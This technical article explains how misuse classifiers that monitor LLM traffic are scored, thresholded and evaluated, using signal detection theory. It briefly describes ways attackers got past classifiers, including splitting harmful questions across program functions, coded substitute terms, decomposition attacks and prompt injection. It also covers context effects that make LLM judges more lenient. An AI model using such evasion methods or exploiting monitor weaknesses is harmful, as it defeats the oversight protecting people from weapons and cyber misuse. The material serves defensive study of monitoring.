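# Base rates, distribution shift and threshold choice in the precision of AI misuse classifiers

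## What misuse classifiers do and how their errors are counted

A misuse classifier is an automated system that checks an AI model's traffic for signs that someone is using the model to do harm. It gives each input a numerical score and flags the input if the score reaches a set threshold. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use these classifiers mainly to catch requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also train the models to refuse such requests, but determined users can get around that training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for adding a separate monitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a typical combination of safeguards, in which a safety-trained model is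 surrounded by input filters, output filters and content monitors.

Suppose a misuse classifier flags 90% of misuse and only 1% of harmless requests. Where misuse is rare, most flags can still be false alarms, because the 1% applies to so many harmless requests. The share of flags that are false alarms also changes when the kind of harmless traffic changes or when the operator moves the threshold. Developers count different things, so readers need to know exactly what a developer is counting to understand these effects.

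### What the classifier looks at

The smallest unit a misuse classifier can screen is a single request. Kramár and colleagues screen prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for offensive hacking help. A classifier can also look at the response alone. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used to run one classifier on requests and another on responses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers evaded both. Some split a harmful question across the functions of a harmless-looking program and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model write "food flavorings" in place of chemical names, which a classifier that sees only the response is unlikely to decode. Anthropic then introduced an exchange classifier, which reads the response as the model produces it, together with the request. In tests with recruited attackers (red-teamers),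 serious breaches fell from 13 in 695,000 queries to 2 in 226,000. The rate fell by about half, though two breaches are too few to estimate it reliably.

For an agent, a language model that works in a loop and calls tools such as e-mail or a web browser, the natural unit is the whole session. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) studies two ways of misusing an agent. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into steps that each look innocent. In a prompt injection, the instruction comes from an e-mail, web page or other outside source that the agent reads, so the user may well be the victim. Deployed classifiers have to cover this outside text too. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cover files, search results and everything else the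 model reads, and text the user never typed can trigger a flag.

Some misuse can be detected only by looking at an account's activity as a whole. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and split the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. In another case, each request from a Russian buyer of goods with both civilian and military uses was for routine office work, such as a price quote, a tender document or a supplier lookup.

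Anthropic scores exchanges with small language models that it fine-tunes, or trains further, on examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. A probe needs much less computation. It is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations, the numbers that model already computes as it processes text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one such probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model. A general-purpose model can also judge text from instructions, without further training. Kramár and colleagues do this with a fixed prompt. Their judge returns a decision instead of a score, so there is no threshold to adjust.

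Developers often chain these systems into a cascade. In the one that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe's classification is used when its score is very low or very high, and the cases in between go to the larger prompted model. Sending 8% of inputs to that model gave a lower error than either component alone, though with wide error bars.

### What a flag sets off

The most obvious consequence of a flag is that the user gets no answer, or one that stops partway. In a cascade, however, a flag from the first stage may only send the exchange to the second. In that case, an inaccurate first stage that flags too readily does little harm beyond adding to the computing bill.

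Anthropic and OpenAI have also used substitution, in which a less capable model answers when a classifier fires. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic believes could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. Opus 5 replaces it when the biology classifier fires. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the same arrangement for an earlier coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which is replaced by GPT-5.2.

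Repeated flags can also have cumulative effects. According to an OpenAI help page, a high volume of recent requests that look risky can trigger slower extra checks on every request from the account, whatever its subject, though a notice about these checks does not mean OpenAI has found a violation. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an organisation that builds on its models may have its access suspended if suspicious traffic passes a certain level. If the organisation has not given each of its end users an identifier, the suspension can affect all of them. For a single identified user, human review and warnings come first. *Preventing AI Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, mentions warnings, reduced access and bans for users who repeatedly trigger a filter.

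*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that monitoring mostly detects and escalates, so whether it lowers the risk depends on what happens next and how fast. The harm from a mistake also depends on the response. A false alarm may take a few seconds of someone's time or cut a company off from a service it relies on, so an error rate that is acceptable in a first-stage probe could be far too high for a rule that suspends accounts.

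### Four outcomes

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 exchanges, 100 are misuse. The classifier flags 90 of those 100 and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

All the basic rates come from this table, and they differ only in which total goes underneath.

- The base rate is the share of all inputs that are truly misuse: 100 out of 10,000, or 1%.
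- Recall is the share of misuse that the classifier flags: 90 out of 100, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags: 99 out of 9,900, or 1%.
- The flag rate is the share of all inputs that it flags, rightly or wrongly: 189 out of 10,000, or 1.89%.
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are truly misuse: 90 out of 189, or about 48%.

The FPR and precision are easy to confuse because both seem to measure how often the classifier is wrong. Here it wrongly flags about 1% of harmless exchanges, yet about 52% of its flags are wrong. The first figure matters most to people sending harmless requests, and the second to reviewers working through the queue of flags.

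In live traffic, the operator can read only the flag rate directly from the logs. Every other figure requires the true labels. Reviewers can estimate precision by labeling the 189 flagged exchanges, though this takes work, but the 10 missed cases are among 9,801 harmless exchanges that nobody has a reason to open.

Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right, is close to useless here. This classifier correctly classifies 90 misuse exchanges and 9,801 harmless ones, an accuracy of 98.91%. A classifier that never flags anything gets all 9,900 harmless exchanges right and scores higher, at 99%, even though it catches no misuse. The problem gets worse as misuse becomes rarer, and the real base rate is probably lower than the 1% used here to keep the numbers round.

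### One conversation, fifty chances

The table counted exchanges. Count conversations and every figure in it changes, even though the classifier has not.

If each harmless exchange has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless conversation of 50 exchanges has a 0.99^50 chance, or about 60.5%, of getting through without a flag. The other 39.5% of such conversations will contain at least one false alarm. Assuming independence usually overstates this share because false alarms cluster. A virologist's conversation may draw several, while a cook's draws none. The share of conversations flagged will still tend to be well above 1%, so an FPR quoted without saying whether it is per exchange or per conversation leaves out much of the information.

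Recall also rises, because the classifier needs to catch only one misuse exchange to flag the conversation. If a conversation contains two and the classifier catches each with 90% probability, it catches at least one 99% of the time, again assuming independence. The base rate changes as well. When 2 of a conversation's 50 exchanges are misuse, 4% of its exchanges count as misuse, but the whole conversation counts as misuse if conversations are the unit.

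Pramod and colleagues score agent sessions message by message and strictly count any flag on a harmless session as a false positive. On a harmful session, they credit a monitor with a catch only if its first flag comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. In one of their examples, the agent drafts a phishing e-mail at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A first flag at message 71 would raise recall if any flag counted, but it would come too late to stop the attack. A flag at message 1 would be luck, or a sign of a monitor that flags everything. All the monitors they tested did poorly by this standard on decomposition attacks, including some that separated harmful from harmless sessions very well.

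Accounts are the least consistent unit for counting misuse. Anthropic bases one analysis on 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but readers can't work out the base rate among requests from that number without also knowing how many accounts and requests there were. An account also doesn't always correspond to one person. In the cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, one group of drone developers held nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work, while a single reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

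### Where the test examples come from

To measure recall and the FPR before deployment, a developer needs inputs with known labels. It collects attacks as the examples of misuse. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to extract weapons information, and kept only those from people whose attempts were not in the training data. Pramod and colleagues started from lists of sub-requests for 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks and used a language model to simulate a full agent session from each list, including tool results.

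The harmless half of a test set allows more choice, and the choice matters a good deal. Classifiers can easily pass prompts that have nothing to do with the dangerous subject. They have more difficulty with harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as a network administrator's question about a vulnerability, which practitioners call hard negatives. The public test set OR-Bench consists of prompts that sound harmful but are not. Other sets contain prompts from real use. WildChat is a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and ToxicChat contains prompts that people sent to an open chatbot, labeled for toxicity rather than for misuse such as seeking help with weapons. Kramár and colleagues calculate separate false-positive rates for four types of harmless input: short unrelated prompts, short hard negatives, hard negatives spread over several turns, and long inputs from random traffic.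 When they choose a threshold, they give the most weight to false positives on the unrelated prompts.

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a sample of real chats. This 0.1% is a flag rate rather than a false positive rate, because some of the chats may be misuse. It approximates the false positive rate if almost none of them are, which seems reasonable to assume for biological weapons but less so for petty fraud.

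The dataset by Pramod and colleagues is split almost evenly between misuse and harmless examples for convenience. If one request in 10,000 is misuse, a developer who wants 500 misuse examples from a random sample of traffic must label about five million requests. Collecting the two classes separately avoids this without affecting recall or the FPR, since each is calculated from only one class. However, it distorts metrics that combine the classes, such as precision. If the classifier in the table above were run on 100 misuse and 100 harmless exchanges of the same kinds, it would raise 90 correct flags and one false alarm, and its precision would be 99% instead of 48%. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues avoid the popular F1 score, which is an average of precision and recall, and report recall at an FPR below 10%.

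### Who decides what misuse is

So far we have treated the labels as simply true. In practice they follow from a written policy, and in some fields that policy could reasonably have been different. These are the dual-use fields, where the same knowledge serves protection and attack. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen. OpenAI counts penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), vulnerability research and malware analysis among the techniques that defenders need and attackers can use. David Stiefel, a biosecurity specialist at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, writes in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026) that most advanced knowledge in biology has legitimate applications.

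Anthropic defines the boundary between content its classifier should block and content it should allow in a set of rules that it calls a constitution. For Fable 5, the company at first blocked almost all biology, including a safety margin of requests that were very likely benign. In August 2026 it redrew the boundary to allow questions about symptoms or laboratory results and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Under the original rules, flagging a patient's question about a blood test was correct when measured against the boundary but a false positive when measured against harm. Anthropic itself describes such flags as false positives. The same classifier scores could therefore give high precision by the first measure and very low precision by the second.

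The label can also depend on the model. Opus 5.5 hands dual-use virology questions over to a weaker model, while Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less capable in biology, has no such fallback. The label can depend on who asks. Life-science organisations that pass a verification programme work under looser rules, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that look risky. It can also depend on whether a failed attack counts. Pramod and colleagues label a session benign if the agent ignores an injected instruction and finishes the user's task. For a classifier that screens incoming text for attacks, the same session would have to count as an attack.

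Two cases published by Anthropic show how the policy for labelling misuse affects error counts. Researchers working for state programmes used Claude to study venoms and toxins. One of them redesigned toxins by computer and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The biology classifier let most of this work through by design, because it was built to keep known weapons of catastrophic potential away from novices, and this was expert work on new compounds that might become medicines. Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from countries it does not serve, and does not assert that the scientists meant harm. Under the policy in force, the exchanges that passed count as harmless inputs classified correctly. A stricter policy would count them as missed misuse, which would raise the measured base rate and lower the measured recall without any change in the traffic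 or the classifier.

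## Signal detection theory and the choice of a threshold

A written policy defines which exchanges count as misuse, but the operator still has to choose the threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also interrupts more harmless users. Signal detection theory is the standard mathematics of this trade-off. It describes a detector with two numbers, one for how far apart the scores of harmless and harmful inputs are and one for where the threshold is. With separate numbers, the operator can tell a better detector from one that merely flags more.

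Signal detection theory came out of work on radar. After the Second World War, the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan studied how operators pick out weak signals from clutter (Acoustics Today, 2015). *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) considered an observer who receives a fluctuating voltage for a set time and must decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) applied the idea to people trying to see a light against a lit background. Green and Swets's textbook *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966) then made it a basic tool of experimental psychology.

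### Two overlapping sets of scores

In signal detection theory, as Landy explains in *Signal Detection Theory*, an observer receives a single number as evidence and has to say whether a signal is present. For a misuse classifier, the number is the score and the signal is misuse. Scores vary within each class, since some harmless questions look more alarming than others. The standard model assumes that the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, and that the two distributions have different means but the same standard deviation.

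In an invented example, a classifier's harmless scores have a mean of 0 and its misuse scores have a mean of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The units don't matter, because shifting or stretching the whole scale, including the threshold, leaves the error rates unchanged. A threshold of 3.09 flags one harmless input in 1,000, an FPR of 0.1%. That threshold is slightly above the average misuse score, so recall is only 46%, even though the two means are three standard deviations apart.

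Discrimination, written d', is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, here 3. A developer with a labelled test set doesn't see the means directly but can measure recall and the FPR, which the formulas of the theory call H (for hits) and FA (for false alarms). The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve: z(p) is the point with a share p of the curve to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.975) is 1.96. A share FA of harmless scores lies above the threshold t, which means that t = −z(FA). A share H of misuse scores lies above it too, and their mean is d', so t = d' − z(H). Setting the two expressions equal gives

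d' = z(H) − z(FA).

The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the means, d'/2, to the threshold. Averaging the two expressions for t and subtracting d'/2 leaves

c = −(z(H) + z(FA))/2.

At c = 0, the classifier's miss rate equals its false positive rate (FPR). When c is positive, the threshold is higher and the miss rate exceeds the FPR. The threshold of 3.09 corresponds to a c of 1.59. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% FPR has a d' of 3.61 and a c of 0.52. Some authors, including Landy, measure the criterion from the mean score of harmless inputs, so values of c from different papers may not be comparable.

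Accuracy depends on the threshold as well as d', as Gondil (2026) shows in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*. He asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then sent them the same request in a fresh context to check. Llama 3.1 405B had a d' of 3.29, well above GPT-5.2's 2.40, but its predictions were right only 80.0% of the time, against 88.9% for GPT-5.2, because its criterion of −0.86 made it predict refusal far too often. Such a model needs a different threshold, whereas a model with a low d' needs better information. Gondil also found that d' depends heavily on the inputs, falling by 40 to 75% on requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. A developer who measures d' on clear-cut examples will therefore overestimate it for borderline ones.

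### The ROC curve and the AUROC

Each threshold gives an operating point, and plotting recall against the FPR for all of them gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In the standard model its equation is H = Φ(z(FA) + d'), where Φ is the inverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a share. Here are four points on the curve for the example.

| Threshold | FPR | Recall | c |
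|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 6.7% | 93% | 0 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 0.83 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% | 1.59 |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 24% | 2.22 |

All four rows describe the same classifier with the same d'. Reducing the FPR from 1% to 0.1% lowers recall by 29 percentage points, and the next tenfold reduction in FPR lowers it by another 22.

The AUROC is the area under this curve, and it equals the chance that a random misuse input scores higher than a random harmless one. To see why, take the misuse inputs that score almost exactly t. Each of them outscores the share of harmless inputs that lie below t, which is 1 − FPR at that threshold. Adding up these shares over all misuse inputs gives the chance of winning the comparison, and it also adds up the area under the curve, one thin horizontal strip at a time. In the standard model, the difference between the two scores follows a bell curve with mean d' and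 variance 1 + 1 = 2, so the chance that it is positive is

AUROC = Φ(d'/√2).

For a d' of 3 this comes to 0.983.

That AUROC looks close to perfect despite a recall of 46% because the AUROC averages recall over every possible FPR, including rates such as 30% and 80% that no chatbot operator would accept. The part of the graph where the FPR is below 0.1% is only 0.001 wide. If the rest of the curve stayed the same, recall there could rise from 0% to 100% and the AUROC would change by at most 0.001.

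### Putting a price on each mistake

The ROC curve shows the available operating points but not which one to use. The most principled way to choose is to assign a loss to each kind of error and minimise the expected total. For an exchange with score x, the expected loss from flagging it is the probability that it is harmless given x, times the loss from a false alarm. The expected loss from letting it through is the probability that it is misuse given x, times the loss from a miss. The operator should flag the exchange when letting it through has the larger expected loss.

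Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into things that a developer can estimate. The odds that an exchange is misuse, once its score is known, equal the odds beforehand times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often misuse produces that score than harmless traffic does. The rule then becomes: flag when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − base rate)/base rate) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss).

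Landy derives the same rule from the values of all four outcomes. In his version, the loss from a false alarm is how much worse it is to flag a harmless exchange than to let it pass, and the loss from a miss is how much worse it is to let misuse pass than to flag it.

For two bell curves with the same spread, the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score, so the rule reduces to a single threshold. The best threshold is d'/2 + ln(β)/d', where β is the right-hand side of the inequality. Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, β is 999/100, or about 10, and the best threshold is 2.27. For a million exchanges, 1,000 of them misuse, the alternatives compare as follows, with the total in units of one false alarm.

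| Threshold | Missed misuse | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 67 | 66,700 | 73,400 |
| 2.27 | 232 | 11,700 | 34,900 |
| 3.09 | 536 | 1,000 | 54,600 |
| Flag nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, β is about 1,000 and the best threshold rises to 3.80, where recall is only 21%. A million exchanges contain ten cases of misuse, and the total cost is about 860, not much less than the 1,000 for flagging nothing. Keeping the old threshold of 2.27 would raise the total cost to about 11,900, or about twelve times the cost of switching the classifier off. Nearly all of that would come from false alarms.

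The best threshold depends on the logarithm of β, so the base rate and the costs have separate, additive effects on it. In the example, a tenfold fall in the base rate raises the best threshold by 0.77, and a tenfold increase in the cost of a miss lowers it by the same amount. With a d' of 1.5 instead of 3, both shifts would double, so a weak classifier's threshold needs more adjustment than a strong one's when the base rate or the costs change.

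Landy uses airport security to show the two effects working against each other. Bombs in luggage are so rare that the base rate favours a high threshold, but missing one would be so terrible that the harm favours a low one. The same conflict arises with misuse involving biological weapons, where the harm from a miss is very hard to estimate. If a miss were as bad as a million false alarms instead of 100, the best threshold at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 would fall from 3.80 to 0.73, and the classifier would flag 23% of all harmless exchanges. People could defend either ratio, depending on how likely they think it is that one answer leads to a death.

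The cost rule thus needs the base rate, the cost ratio and the shape of both score distributions. Operators cannot read the base rate from their logs, and they may disagree about the cost ratio by a factor of thousands. The rule also treats every error of one kind as equally bad. But a researcher's tenth false alarm in an afternoon probably does more harm than the first, and missing a question about a common poison is less serious than missing a protocol for making a pathogen more transmissible. Intuition is a poor substitute for the calculation. Landy describes a common finding, which psychologists call conservatism, that people move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough when one kind of case is much rarer or one kind of error is much more harmful.

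The rule can still be useful in reverse, to find how much worse than a false alarm a miss must be for a given threshold to be the best choice. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a threshold of 3.09 is best only if a miss is about 8.5 times as bad as a false alarm. At 1 in 100,000, a miss must be about 850 times as bad. An operator who finds the implied ratio absurd has a reason to change the threshold, even without knowing the right ratio exactly.

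Long before language models, internet security developers chose thresholds by weighing the harm of each kind of error. Bursztein (2018), in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, reports that Gmail's developers deliberately kept false positives to 0.05%, because users hate to lose a real e-mail, and accepted 0.1% of spam in the inbox. For account recovery, where someone claims to have lost access to their account, he recommends the opposite balance, since turning away some rightful owners is better than letting a hacker in. If Gmail's scores fitted the standard model, its two error rates would imply a d' of about 6.4 and a c of only 0.1. With discrimination that good, the developers could make one kind of error rarer and still keep the other very rare. At a d' of 3, no threshold would come close to achieving both rates.

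### False-positive budgets and review queues

Many operators choose a threshold by deciding how many harmless requests they are willing to flag, without estimating the harm from each kind of error. The Neyman-Pearson rule sets a limit on the false-positive rate (FPR) and then gets as much recall as possible within it. Scientists usually test hypotheses the same way. As Landy points out, the FPR is the Type I error rate, the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis. For a limit of 0.1%, the operator puts the threshold at the score that only one in 1,000 requests in a harmless calibration set exceeds. Cunningham and colleagues did roughly this when they set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of a sample of real chats.

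Setting the threshold by a fixed false positive rate (FPR) is attractive because the operator needs to know only how harmless traffic scores, not the base rate, the costs of errors or even what misuse looks like. Neyman and Pearson proved that flagging the inputs with the highest likelihood ratios gives the greatest recall for a given FPR. A real classifier is guaranteed to achieve this recall only if its scores rank inputs in the order of their likelihood ratios.

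A small budget requires a large calibration set. Of 10,000 harmless examples, only ten lie above a threshold set for 0.1%, so chance alone could easily make the true FPR half or nearly twice the intended figure. The harmless examples must also resemble the traffic that the classifier will receive. If new customers send more harmless questions that sound alarming, the classifier will exceed its budget even though the threshold hasn't changed. Finally, the rule ignores how much misuse the flags catch. A budget of 0.1% produces about 1,000 false alarms per million exchanges, whether those exchanges contain 1,000 cases of misuse or ten.

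If people read every flag, the operator can instead set the threshold by how many flags they can check. Suppose a team can check 1,000 flags a day and the service handles a million exchanges a day. The operator flags the 1,000 exchanges with the highest scores, which requires neither labels nor estimates of how harmful each type of error is. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the threshold in the example is 3.09 and recall is 46%.

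Under this rule, recall depends on factors unrelated to risk. If traffic doubles and the team stays the same size, the threshold rises to 3.29 and recall drops to about 38%. The rule also responds the wrong way to a wave of attacks. If misuse became a hundred times more common, there would be more high scores for the same 1,000 review places, so the threshold would rise to 3.24 and recall would fall to 40%. The reviewers would find many more cases but miss a larger share. The cost rule would instead lower the threshold from 3.80 to 2.27. The operator can use the gap between the two rules' thresholds to estimate how many reviewers to hire.

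The rules can be combined. Bursztein recommends human review for high-stakes cases where the classifier is unsure, which in effect creates two thresholds. The system automatically blocks anything above the upper threshold, and reviewers handle the cases between the two, so their capacity determines how low the lower threshold can be.

### When the curves differ in width

All the recalls above assume that both classes have the same spread. That assumption is mostly a convenience, and it strongly affects recall at very low FPRs. The following table varies the spread of the misuse scores and shifts their mean to keep the AUROC at 0.983. The harmless scores are unchanged.

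| Spread of misuse scores | Mean of misuse scores | Recall at 10% FPR | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.37 | 99% | 54% | 8% |
| 1 | 3.00 | 96% | 75% | 46% |
| 1.67 | 4.12 | 96% | 86% | 73% |

AUROC does not distinguish the three classifiers. At a 10% FPR, the first detects slightly more misuse than the other two, but at a 0.1% FPR it detects 8% of misuse while the last detects 73%.

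Plotting z(H) against z(FA) shows whether the spreads are equal. If they are, the plot is a straight line with a slope of 1. The slope equals the spread of the harmless scores divided by that of the misuse scores, so it is less than 1 if the misuse scores vary more. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran this check on three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters as they answered factual questions. Correct answers took the place of the signal, and the score was the average log-probability the model gave to the words of its own answer. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are). At a temperature of 1, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.63 for the two models trained to follow instructions and from 0.78 to 0.84 for the third, which had not been. The last row of the table above has a slope of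 0.6.

Cacioli's scores measure confidence in an answer to a quiz question, so they can't show which group's scores vary more in misuse detection. The scores may not follow a bell curve either. For the third model, the slope of 0.78 implies that scores for correct answers vary more, but a direct fit of the two curves to the same data gave a ratio of 1.17, which implies that they vary less. His scoring method also marked about 30% of correct answers as wrong. The study is still a good reason to check the spread of the scores before relying on the standard formulas.

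In misuse classifiers, either class could plausibly have the more variable scores. Misuse ranges from blunt requests to carefully disguised ones, which should spread out its scores. Harmless traffic covers everything else that people ask about, and some of it will score higher than most attacks. Where the harmless scores vary more, the likelihood ratio rises with the score up to a point and then falls. In the first row of the table, it peaks at a score of about 3.2, and an input that scores above 4.9 is more typical of harmless traffic than of misuse. A single threshold is then no longer the best rule. Landy notes that when the spreads are unequal, the ideal observer uses two cut-offs and treats scores between them differently from scores at either end.

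A small group of unusual users can reduce recall at a low FPR as much as a misshapen curve can. Suppose that 0.2% of harmless exchanges come from people such as virologists, whose questions score exactly like misuse, and that everything else follows the running example. The AUROC barely changes, from 0.983 to 0.982, but the FPR at the old threshold of 3.09 almost doubles, to 0.19%. Returning the FPR to 0.1% requires raising the threshold to 3.41, which lowers recall from 46% to 34%. At an FPR of 0.1%, the highest-scoring 0.1% of harmless exchanges determine the threshold, and how the rest score hardly matters. The only safe way to learn the recall at a low FPR is to measure it at that FPR.

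### Prompted judges and their hidden thresholds

The rules so far all require a score and a threshold that can be moved. A prompted judge like the one Kramár and colleagues used returns only a verdict, but it still has an operating point, because its recall and FPR on labelled examples determine a d' and a c. That c depends on the model's training, the wording of the prompt and whatever else is in the context, and no developer sets it directly as a number.

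Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested how much the wording of a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, affects refusals. They gave 13 models the same requests under eight families of system prompt. One family told the model to prioritise refusing unsafe requests, another to answer directly where possible, and others to ask for clarification, rely on evidence or treat quoted text as untrusted. Each family had three levels of clarity, from vague instructions to explicit ones with a default for doubtful cases. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm.

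The prompts moved the criterion much more than they moved discrimination. The effects were measured by partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor accounts for once the effects of the other factors are set aside. It was 0.286 for c and 0.080 for d' for the prompt family factor, and 0.188 for c and 0.014 for d' for the clarity factor, whose effect on d' was not statistically significant. All 13 models refused more readily under the prompts that emphasised refusal (average c of 0.302) than under those that emphasised answering (0.553). For a model with a d' of 2.4, roughly the average in the study, that difference would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4.0% to 6.7%. A developer who looked only at unsafe requests would think the stricter prompt had improved the model.

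Prompts had some effect on d', which averaged 2.46 under the answering prompts and 2.25 under those that stressed evidence. That difference of 0.21 amounts to about 0.1 on each of z(H) and z(FA), whereas the difference in c between the refusing and answering prompts amounts to 0.25 on each. By this measure, the effect on the criterion is between two and three times as large as the effect on d'.

The study has several weaknesses as evidence about misuse classifiers. It measured what models refuse, which is not quite the same as what they recognise as harmful, and it counted a clarifying question or a safe alternative as a failure to refuse. Its formulas assume that the score distributions for harmful and benign requests have equal spreads. A small language model labelled the responses, and one human rater who checked 105 responses from the frontier models agreed with only 69% of the final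 labels.

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested ten open-weight models on 850 requests, but the three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on only 28 to 30. Samples that small make d' unstable. If a model makes no errors, z is infinite, and the usual remedy is to add half a case to each of the four outcomes. On a single pass through eight unsafe and 20 safe requests, a flawless model would then get a d' of about 3.6, purely because of the correction. Gupta and Tanwisuth therefore repeated the analysis on the same 28 requests for all 13 models. The prompt family still had a larger effect on c (0.215) than on d' (0.060), and the gap was wider for the ten models with full data (0.360 against 0.063). The main result does not depend on the frontier models, but their individual scores deserve little weight.

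Cacioli's results suggest that prompting may not reliably adjust a model's threshold. In a side experiment, he told his models to answer either liberally or conservatively, and their criterion did not shift in steps as intended. The conservative prompt moved c by at most 0.11 and lowered discrimination by 0.11 to 0.25, so it disrupted the models more than it made them cautious. His models were small and the task was different, but a developer who adds "flag only when you are certain" to a judge's instructions should check how this affects both the criterion and discrimination.

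Text other than instructions can also move the threshold. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three open models check solutions to math problems. A false alarm was a report of an error in a solution that human annotators had marked as correct. In some runs, the context already contained an episode in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution. In others, it contained an unrelated exchange of the same length. The task was byte-for-byte identical. The earlier repair lowered the false-alarm rate in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points.

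Fewer false alarms could mean better judgement or greater leniency, so the study also tested the models on faulty solutions. Compared with an empty context, c moved toward leniency in all 15 combinations, and the shift remained significant in 13 after correction for multiple tests. No change in d' remained significant, but the design could detect a change in d' only if it was twice as large as a detectable change in c. On one model, the earlier episode had a clearer effect than an outright instruction to be lenient. The shift happened to help here, since 82% of 50 false alarms checked by hand from one of the models were plainly wrong. The same shift would harm a monitor that already misses too much. The study had excluded two models beforehand because their verdicts hardly responded to framing, and one of them moved in the opposite direction, so the shift is not universal.

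These were mathematical proofs and calculations, but pipelines that screen for misuse can have the same structure. A monitor that reviews an agent's session step by step, with its earlier verdicts still in context, may apply a different threshold at the end than it did at the start.

Telling the judge how rare misuse is may not correct the threshold reliably. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested the equivalent with six language models that judged whether German texts were written by a person or by an AI. He raised the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, which by Bayes' rule should add ln 16, or 2.77, to the log odds that a model gives to "AI". In models with only their initial training, the log odds shifted by just 6 to 51% of that amount. After the further training that turns a model into an assistant, five of the six shifted too far, by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount.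 The stated share acted mainly on the criterion, as it should, but the size of the effect varied with the model and the phrasing. Laubrock's shares are also far from 1 in 100,000, so his results give no assurance that a model would handle such a figure correctly.

Replacing the model can also shift the threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 44 open models whether a given tool would help in a described situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They calculated the strength of the evidence in each question by a fixed rule, so that the correct boundary between yes and no was 0 for every model. One release of Mistral-Small-24B had a criterion of +2.18, meaning that it required too much evidence before answering yes. Another release of the same size had a criterion of −1.10, meaning that it required too little. An operator who upgraded a judge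 between such releases could change its flag rate considerably without editing the prompt.

A developer can measure the judge's operating point by running it on labelled examples with exactly the prompt and context that it will have in use. A developer who can see the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" can also use them as a score and set an explicit threshold by any of the rules above. That threshold would be valid only for the setup in which the developer chose it. In Laubrock's experiments, swapping the order of the two possible answers moved c by 0.78 on average, about three times the difference in c between Gupta and Tanwisuth's refusing and answering prompts.

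## How precision changes when base rates or inputs change

Even if a classifier's threshold, recall and FPR stay the same as in testing, its precision can fall from almost 100% to below 1% because misuse is rarer in live traffic than in the test set.

### From recall and the FPR to precision

Call the base rate b. Among N exchanges, bN are misuse, and the classifier correctly flags b × recall × N of them. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and it wrongly flags (1 − b) × FPR × N. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, so N cancels:

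precision = (b × recall)/(b × recall + (1 − b) × FPR).

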